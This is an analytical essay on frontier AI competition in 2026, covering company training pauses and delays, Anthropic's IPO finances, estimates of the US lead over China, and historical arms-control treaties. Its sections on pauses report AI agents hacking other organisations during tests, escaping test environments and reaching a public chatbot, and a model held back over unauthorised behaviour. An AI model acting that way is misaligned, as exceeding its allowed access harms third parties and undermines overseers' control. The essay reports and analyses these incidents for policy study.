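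But Anthropic's conduct in the same months was more cautious than its policy. It held back its model Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The delay, the longest of the year, began before the summer's break-ins, and the model's power as a hacking tool was enough to justify it. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that OpenAI was also holding models back by August, though by then it had an attack of its own to explain. A company's researchers can still use a model that it keeps from customers, so the delay hurt Anthropic's sales more than its research.

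In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, which set off a race anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The episode only slightly supports the pessimists' view that developers will keep racing, because OpenAI had little reason to hold back just because a start-up with roughly 50 employees had.

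### Pauses that followed break-ins

On 18 August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company also paused 25% of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could secure its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, six days after the large run restarted.

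The September pause was broader. OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, lists the chatbot incident among several security incidents. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about the model's unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

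OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol that same week and pitched it as nearly as good as Astra at a much lower price, according to thezvi's *AI #188*. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra was out too. *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist, dates the model's safety documentation to 17 November and reports that OpenAI rated the model's ability to improve AI as "High". OpenAI therefore skipped one version of its best model and had a successor ready about seven weeks later.

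OpenAI calls the cost of the pause "real" but gives no figure, so it is hard to say how large it was. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), one person told Reuters in October that OpenAI was telling investors its growth had sped up since the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and should reach $70 billion by the end of the year. If those figures are right, the pause doesn't seem to have hurt sales much.

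Anthropic and Meta also slowed down after their models broke into other organisations. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and had paused for several weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Meta's Muse model had broken into another company during a test, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

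It is hard to tell from these pauses how much competitive pressure the companies were under. A company with no competitors might have paused to avoid being sued, and one under intense pressure might have paused because another break-in would have hurt it more than a few weeks' delay.

Google's conduct suggests that the companies had some choice, though. In September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, it disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. It then released four new Gemini models in about seven weeks. A break-in doesn't force a company to stop, so OpenAI's managers deserve some credit for stopping. The cases differ in seriousness, however. Gemini had guessed a password or found credentials that someone had left in public, while OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments more than once.

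### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, is a better test. Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

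The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. The company adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt.

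Anthropic used the delay to strengthen its defences. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had already moved dozens of people from training and related teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 more. It fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing environments that make its model weights harder to steal. An owner who cared only about profit would want much of this too, because the weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property. The delay was therefore only partly a sacrifice for public safety, even though no break-in forced it.

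The delay was also less new than the headlines suggested. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had told investors about it in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, which listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to the business. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including new versions of Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading. The training run it postponed would have earned nothing for months.

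Tech Trenches goes a little too far when it also asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody outside saw the original start date. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic had also given METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, access to its internal data and staff, so METR could presumably check a start date. But METR's published finding was about acceleration. In November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

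### How much six weeks and 14 days are worth

Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12% to 23% of a six- to 12-month lead over Chinese companies. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time but far from all of it, according to Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

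The six-week delay looks much smaller compared with the time that safety research needs. In September, Amodei thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is 6% to 12% of that. METR's estimate makes the delay look smaller still. A company working at twice last year's speed could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 21 months at last year's speed.

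In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) writes that the 14-day wait is so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its own AI. Six 14-day waits would then postpone the disaster by only 84 days.

Häggström says he is being generous in assuming that all progress stops during each wait. In fact Anthropic can go on using the previous model. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does, the wait delays the next generation by

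14 × (1 − 1/k) days

With a modest improvement of 20% (k = 1.2), the delay is 2.3 days per generation, or 14 days over all six. The delay is a week if the new model would double the speed of research, and nearly 13 days if it would make research ten times faster. The wait does very little today and has more effect when one model would greatly speed up work on the next, which is the situation Amodei fears most. The design is sensible, but the delay can never exceed two weeks per generation, however dangerous the new model is. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would raise that limit.

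Häggström is angrier that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, unconditionally. Alexander, by contrast, has argued against companies stopping alone and raising awareness. If OpenAI were three months behind Anthropic in reaching the same dangerous point, and Anthropic stopped for good, the world would gain three months, about as much as the 84 days Häggström dismisses, unless Anthropic's example also persuaded OpenAI or the government to act. So the case for stopping alone depends largely on how others would respond.

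Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is some evidence that rivalry between states sustains the race, because that rivalry limits how far even a willing company will go. He also thinks that AI's benefits are great and that it can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out he was wrong.

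### How the rivals responded

Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and want developers to prove they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They announce no new delay, and present September's pause as a decision OpenAI had to make "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

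This statement suggests that OpenAI would hold back more readily if it knew that others were doing so, as a company in an assurance game would. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could write the same sentence, since it would also like its rivals to commit themselves to limits. OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity figures, which it regards as commercially sensitive, is better evidence. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Amodei welcomed the figures as a step towards a common measure of capability.

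Publishing a perplexity figure is much easier than slowing down, and the measure has flaws. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the essay doesn't specify who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. An agreement on those terms would lack both the monitoring and the sanctions that Ostrom found in successful agreements.

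In September, Altman had set himself a higher standard, writing that pacing meant moving more slowly than was possible and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run is safe, before any major run expected to make its models much more capable. Two weeks later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was consistent with that standard.

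The companies' releases after Amodei's first essay, published on 12 September, show little commercial restraint:

| When | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| **22 September** | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| **About 1 October** | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| **From about 1 October** | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, then Carbon and Hydrogen |
| **9 November** | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
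| **Mid-November** | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| **Mid-November** | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |
| **Early December** | Google | Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate |

Google is the most important case because Hassabis had supported a more controlled pace in September. Google's Neon model replaced Argon after only about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. In the first week of December, GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini Update* (2026) reported Google's announcement that Gemini now plays a significant part in developing new models. According to therandomarchivist, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had said in October that the company was getting onto the "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected this to speed up its work over the next year.

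OpenAI paused publicly in September, and rivals did not visibly match it. This is the year's clearest result, and it supports the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But the support is weaker because companies train models months before selling them, so autumn's releases mostly reflect decisions from the summer. A rival may also have slowed its research without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic, for example, sold new models while it postponed a training run. Google was also catching up. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* places the model third on a widely used index of AI performance, behind larger and slower models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable company, so a follower adds little danger directly, although it shrinks the lead that the top company could use to be more cautious.

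Anthropic's delay became public only a few weeks before December, so it is too early to judge the response to it. These cases don't show whether the US government would block a slowdown, because the delays were too small to threaten the American lead.

### Bills, revenue and the share price

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the first frontier AI company to sell shares to the public. It had good reason to want the money. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and although $94.3 billion of that was an accounting effect of its own rising valuation, the rest was still a loss of about $10 billion. Its revenue for the nine months was $33.2 billion, roughly 13 times as much as a year earlier, with about $17 billion of it in the third quarter, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

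Anthropic had also promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. At the third quarter's rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion, so the payments due within a year would use up all of it, and the whole commitment would equal about 13 years of revenue. The company can pay only if it keeps growing fast or keeps raising money, which fits the market explanation of the race.

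Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Another 47% increase would bring fourth-quarter revenue to about $25 billion. If everything Anthropic sold arrived six weeks late, that quarter's revenue would be roughly 16%, or $4 billion, lower. Postponing one training run must cost much less in the short term, because existing models keep selling. The loss might come in 2027, if the next model arrives late and customers have gone elsewhere.

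The share sale brought in $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic, and a private sale added $26 billion. This eased the pressure on the company by more than covering the computing bills due within a year. Anthropic had told investors about the delay before the sale, and one analyst estimated that they ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic's decision to keep to the delay before it had raised this money is evidence against the view that spending commitments force companies to race. But the decision also fits the prediction that companies will accept restraint when it does them little harm, since investors evidently thought that a delay of a month or so would do little.

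The share price then moved a great deal in two weeks:

| When | Price |
|---|---|
| **Offer price** | $83.00 |
| **First trade, 19 November** | $111.50 |
| **Close, 19 November** | $97.17 |
| **Low on 25 November** | $73.85 |
| **Last close before Amodei's essay** | $91.88 |
| **Close on 30 November, the day of the essay** | $106.45 |

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but no one can tell from a single day how much of the rise came from investors rewarding caution. Investors had been able to read about the delay since October, and the price had already risen 24% from its low before Amodei's essay appeared. On the day of the announcement, MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was also adding Anthropic to its global ones, and funds that track an index have to buy whatever joins it. The whole sector had been volatile too. thezvi writes in *AI #196* that the market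 had fallen so far that Trump stepped in to reinstate Jensen Huang, whose departure as head of Nvidia had unsettled investors. It is just as hard to tell how much of the fall in AI stocks after Amodei's first essay in September was due to that essay.

OpenAI is still waiting to list. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay its listing, and Brockman now believes it will be ready in 2027. OpenAI let its main rival list first, which is mild evidence that Altman meant it. But OpenAI still has capital despite the delay. In October it was hurrying to secure private investors before Anthropic's sale, and it reportedly sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion before counting the new money. Falling share prices in November gave it another reason to wait.

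Anthropic faces a harder test in 2027. PitchBook, a financial data company, expects that to be the weakest year in its forecast for the shares, partly because early holders will be able to sell in stages around Anthropic's first earnings reports. If Anthropic extends its delay in January, shareholders will be watching every quarter's results, and GPT-6.2 Astra and the new Gemini models will already be on sale. An extension of several months under those conditions would be much stronger evidence against the market explanation than the first six weeks of delay were.

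### Who can overrule the investors

OpenAI and Anthropic both have legal arrangements meant to stop investors from deciding how cautious the companies are. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that its business would become a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission as well as its shareholders' interests, and that its nonprofit parent would keep control. OpenAI decided this after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, so they may have done as much to protect the structure as its own design did.

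The nonprofit's board has used its strongest power once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him but could not run the company without its employees, many of whom held valuable stakes in it. The nonprofit is also a large shareholder in the business, so its wealth now grows when OpenAI does.

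Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic shares and can choose a majority of its directors. In 2025 the trust appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to the board. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust protects against a small group of impatient investors but not against nearly all of them acting together.

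Some of the new investors have a direct interest in speed. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), the buyers in the private sale included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, which make AI chips or parts for them, and Google, which is both a supplier and a rival. Together they bought less than 2% of the company, at the offer price, so they can't dictate its policy. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10%.

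On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Public benefit status helps a chief executive keep such a promise because it lets directors defend a costly delay against shareholders who would rather have the profit, but it doesn't require directors to delay anything. Amodei announced Anthropic's pauses himself, and Altman and Brockman announced OpenAI's. Those pauses came from executives who wanted to slow down, so they don't show that a trust or a nonprofit parent could make an unwilling executive do so.

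## What a US slowdown would mean against China

Amodei would slow down without China doing the same, but only as far as the American lead allows. How far that is depends on how long the lead is and how much of it a slowdown would use up. Researchers have tried to estimate both.

### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. Since 2023, every model at the top of that index has come from the United States. Chinese models released up to December 2025 trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

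Estimates from 2026 vary too. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months.

One reason for the disagreement is that Epoch AI dates a model from its public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, therefore adds two months to the American lead.

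How Chinese models compare with American ones also depends on the choice of tests. When Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July, it published results on 35 tests. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But a company can pick tests that suit its model. Tom's Hardware reports that on an independent index in November, the best Chinese model scored 47 points and the best American model scored 65.

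Some writers give the gap as a percentage. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites a Stanford report that the best American and Chinese models differ by 2.7% in performance. That figure is a poor guide to the gap in time, because two models can score almost the same on an easy test and still be many months apart on hard tasks. The measured gap also depends on the date, and will be smaller just after a big Chinese release than it was the day before.

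A gap of six or seven months between released models, or eight or nine counting the hidden ones, fits most of this evidence.

### What China gains by following

A US slowdown would shrink the American lead less if Chinese companies depended on American progress for their own. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind the leader. Chinese companies can train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. They can also copy published techniques, steal secrets, or buy training data cheaply a few months after American companies have paid full price.

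According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should put China about 13 months behind. The IFP estimates that distillation reduces this lag by about half, or 6.5 months. ChinaTalk thinks that all the methods together reduce it by a little more, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

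A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. At that rate, a tenfold advantage would be worth about 11 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at one to two years. The time gained from a given computing advantage is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two.

The estimate for distillation is even less certain, since ChinaTalk itself describes the evidence as scarce. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot denies Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits a new design. A company can also follow the leader without any access to its model, because knowing that something can be done is sometimes enough. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's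 system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

### If American companies limited their inputs

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, American companies limit the inputs to AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead substantially, but probably not eliminate it.

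The main reason is that each step up in capability requires several times as much computing power as the last. If American companies gave up half of their computing power, their advantage over China would fall from 16 times to 8 times, which on the IFP's figures would shorten their lead by only 3.25 months. The table extends this calculation to show the eventual lead in months under two assumptions, because it is unclear whether following the leader halves any gap or always shortens it by 6.5 months.

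| US advantage in computing power | Lead if China can't follow | Lead if following closes half | Lead if following is worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16 times (now)** | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| **8 times** | 9.75 | 4.9 | 3.25 |
| **4 times** | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 |

American companies could therefore give up half their computing power and stay ahead under either assumption. If they gave up three-quarters, they might lose the whole lead.

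The calculation assumes that China's computing power stays divided. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects that success depends on how much computing power a single project has, so China could catch up by concentrating its chips better than the United States does. Suppose a leading American company has 16 times as much computing power as each of five equal Chinese companies. If the five pooled their chips, the American advantage would fall to about 3 times, or a lead of roughly 5.5 months. Beijing has the authority to order this, but it would have to make fierce rivals work together, and American companies could pool their chips in response.

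Limiting automated research carries a different risk. ChinaTalk finds that China is closest to the United States in coding, which makes up most of AI research. If only American companies gave up automated research, Chinese companies might progress faster, even with slightly worse coding models. A shortage of chips would slow them down, since automated researchers need computing power both to run and to test their ideas, but past trends can't show how much.

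### Whether the gap in computing power will last

The American advantage also depends on rules that the government may not enforce. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies computing power equivalent to about 760 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule took effect three days later. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models.

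In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of that rented power that the rule stops delays China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would require the rule to stop roughly half. The delay in capabilities would probably be shorter, because Chinese companies could still follow American work.

The rule may already be having an effect. Lin reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu is behind schedule on its GLM-5.5 model, which was due in November and could slip into 2027. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, Tencent's president has told analysts that the company will train its models more slowly.

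But the rule exempts computing power that companies use only to recommend content, and officials will decide which uses qualify. It also doesn't yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, and smugglers can get around it. A slowdown might weaken enforcement further, because chipmakers would need new buyers if American AI companies bought less.

Asia Society doubts that export controls on AI chips can preserve the US lead over China, since that lead shrank while the US was tightening them. 80,000 Hours argues that the controls work where governments enforce them. After Malaysia started requiring permits to export AI chips, China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Both points can be true, because loosely enforced controls may have slowed China without stopping it from catching up.

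### If they only delayed releases

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. If they hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies have to wait about that much longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk expects the true gap between the two countries to stay about the same, or even widen.

By its figures, China is now about nine months behind the best hidden American models. A longer delay could widen that gap to as much as 13 to 14 months, the lag China would have if it relied on its own computing power. But the public would compare Chinese models with American ones that were already eight months old. The visible gap would be between one month, if the Chinese companies had lost no ground, and about five and a half months, if they had lost as much as possible. In either case China would look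 closer than it does today, which might lead politicians to end the delay.

The argument assumes that Chinese companies learn mainly from released models. Stolen model weights and leaked ideas would still reach them during the delay, and keeping a model secret for longer gives thieves more time to steal it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that American defences against distillation have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. If the defences keep working, China should fall further behind even without a delay. A delay would then slow China less, because Chinese companies would already have lost most of what it would take from them.

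Holding models back also costs money. An opinion article in The Brussels Times notes that DeepSeek charges $0.14 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) a customer sends to V4 Flash, while OpenAI charges $5 for GPT-5.5. Customers waiting for a better American model may settle for a cheap Chinese one. In ChinaTalk's view, the lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese companies. So far, China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

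More importantly, a release delay does not slow research. It even makes an agreement to slow research harder to keep, because it hides progress, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a cheat more time to build a lead. A government that delayed releases would therefore need inspectors inside the companies more than it does now.

### What Beijing has said and proposed

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", The Brussels Times reports. Telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the Global Times that American AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running", according to Sputnik. These public statements come from the Chinese government and from Chinese and Russian state media. They show how Beijing wants to present the proposal, but not what it would accept in private.

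China has its own plans for governing AI. The World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body founded on 29 July, promotes open models and focuses on poorer countries. Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in a speech at the World AI Conference that month, according to Trivium China, a research firm.

These plans share the benefits of AI, as Babic and Wong recommend, but they make pacing harder. The speed of development is easier to limit if only a few companies can build advanced systems, and open models give many more people a starting point. The plans also suit China commercially, since its companies give away their best models and would gain users if American companies slowed down.

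Xi made a state visit to Washington in September, the first by a Chinese leader in eleven years. He repeated that people must always keep AI under control, but did not agree to slow its development. The two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a dialogue about advanced AI. The next exchange is due in China by November.

It is unclear whether that exchange took place. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei praises only the September steps, which weakly suggests that no larger agreement followed. In the meantime, the United States had issued the rule on rented chips. That was unfavorable to talks, although Beijing is ambivalent about American chips. It has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which Washington had approved for sale, to protect China's own chipmakers.

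### Why a country that is catching up may refuse a freeze

If both countries stopped at today's level, China would stay about seven months behind. If its leaders expect the gap to shrink to three months within a few years, a freeze would mean giving up four months of relative progress. They would accept that only if they valued the added safety more. The Brussels Times makes this case, arguing that China would be accepting a limit just as its advantages were becoming clear. China is adding power stations much faster than the United States and can connect data centres to the grid without a political fight.

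The same reasoning makes a freeze attractive to a country that expects to fall further behind. The chip rules may be moving China towards that position. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that an essay by the Shanghai investor Bob Chen, "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour", circulated widely before it was taken down. But if the gap is about to widen, Washington has less reason to offer a freeze. The two sides are most likely to agree when neither is confident about where the gap is heading, or when both fear the technology too much to care about the gap.

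The effect on the American lead also depends on how the limit is designed. If both countries slow to the same speed, the lead remains. If they instead agree to stop at a fixed level of capability, American companies will reach it first and wait while Chinese companies catch up. Beijing should therefore prefer the fixed level, and Washington the shared speed. A deal might combine the two, for example by setting a fixed level but letting the United States keep its advantage in chips.

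### Why Amodei pairs pacing with chip controls

Besides the limits on chip exports, Amodei wants action against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" to give them time to slow down. He gave a related reason in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, saying that if the US and China are nearly level, each will rationally keep pushing ahead. In May 2026, Anthropic argued for securing a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it said would also help safety talks with Chinese experts.

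The first part of this reasoning is sound, because a country with a longer lead can slow down for longer before it has to worry about its rival. The claim about talks is more doubtful. A large lead might persuade Beijing that it can't win and should settle for joint limits, or that it will soon be at America's mercy. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that has fallen far behind often keeps racing while the leader pauses.

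The package offers China little. China would slow its research, still be unable to buy the best chips, and stay behind. It would gain some safety from American restraint, but it would get much of that without slowing its own research if American companies slowed down alone. Chinese officials could understand Amodei's plan correctly and still see it as containment, because keeping China behind is one of its stated aims, even though he wants the lead for the sake of safety.

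Washington could offer to ease its chip export controls in return for Chinese limits on AI development. Amodei rules this out in his November essay, where he wants safety talks "while also holding the line on export controls". One reason to refuse the trade is that chips are hard to take back if China breaks its promise. But the offer may become less valuable to China over time. One analyst told the French news agency AFP that the new controls could accelerate China's switch to domestic chips, which would give it less reason to accept limits in exchange for American ones.

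### How far the United States could slow down alone

American politicians tend to treat any slowdown as a loss to China. Even Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they create, thought it important to stay ahead, according to Sputnik, citing Reuters.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this constraint is more psychological than technical. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, no one had a clear answer. Many point to Chinese strengths that matter little for a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace missing chips. Stories about scientists returning to China are also misleading. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

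Qian is right that a government can't reach a target it hasn't set. But some of the apparent anxiety is reasonable caution. The existing lead is fairly well measured, at least for released models. The value of following is a rough estimate, and nobody has measured how China would respond to a slowdown or how large a lead the United States needs for its security. A careful government would allow for the possibility that the lead is only two or three months, or that automated research will soon make each month matter more.

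Even so, by the usual figures, American companies could show more restraint than any of them has so far and still keep a lead. If they worked at half speed for a year, they would give up six months of progress. A seven-month lead would then shrink to one month if Chinese companies kept to their present speed, or to four months if having less American work to follow cut Chinese progress by a quarter.

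The American lead would shrink faster under a complete stop than under a slowdown. Chinese companies would probably match today's American models in about seven months, the same lag as now. Going further would be harder, because they would have nobody left to follow, and with their own computing power alone they would have needed 13 or 14 months to get even that far.

The United States could therefore slow down alone for several months at modest risk, and a six-week delay is well within that limit. It could not safely gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Two years at half speed would mean losing a year of progress, which would more than erase the present lead unless Chinese companies slowed down too. If the chip controls and the defences against distillation doubled that lead, the United States might just manage the first extra year alone, but it would probably need Chinese companies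 to slow down as well for the second.

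## Whether earlier races stopped before or after a disaster

The United States and China would not be the first rivals to limit a dangerous technology together. If the strong structural claim is right, earlier rivals should have done so only after a catastrophe. Six well-known cases of restraint offer a rough test. The table asks the same five questions about each of them, and about frontier AI:

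| Case | Disaster or near miss first? | Parties that mattered | Gain from continuing | Substitute | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty, 1922** | A world war, in which the signatories were allies | Five, later three | Security and status, at a ruinous price | Cruisers, submarines, aircraft | Yes, battleships are hard to hide |
| **Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963** | Fallout and the Cuban crisis | Three | Better warheads | Underground tests | Yes, from a distance |
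| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | No | Mainly two | Little, in American eyes | Nuclear weapons | No |
| **Asilomar conference, 1975** | No | A small scientific community | Discoveries, little money yet | Weakened bacteria, safer laboratories | Partly, through research funders |
| **Montreal Protocol, 1987** | The ozone hole, with no known deaths | A few governments and chemical firms | Modest profits | New refrigerants, within years | Yes, by trade records and air samples |
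| **Limits on editing embryos, after 2018** | Three births, with no known illness | Many clinics | Little so far | Embryo screening | Seldom before a birth |
| **Frontier AI, 2026** | Break-ins and a false intelligence report | Two states and a few companies | Very large | Wider use of present models, at best | Poorly |

### Battleships, until the money argument changed

At the end of the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships against one another. Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history, and Japan's parliament voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. The three countries stopped in February 1922, when they signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It set the ratio of American, British and Japanese capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 5:5:3, with smaller fleets for France and Italy. The three countries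 also scrapped ships that were already afloat or half built.

The war influenced this treaty mostly through its financial effects. The U.S. Navy's history of the conference gives financial concerns the largest role, since France and Italy had war damage to repair and the American economy had fallen into a deep recession. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the chief Japanese delegate also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet, which was a greater danger to Japan than a limit on its own fleet. President Harding also had a threat ready, telling his secretary of state that if friendly talk failed, the Americans would say "God damn you, it's a race!", according to the historian Roger Dingman's article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

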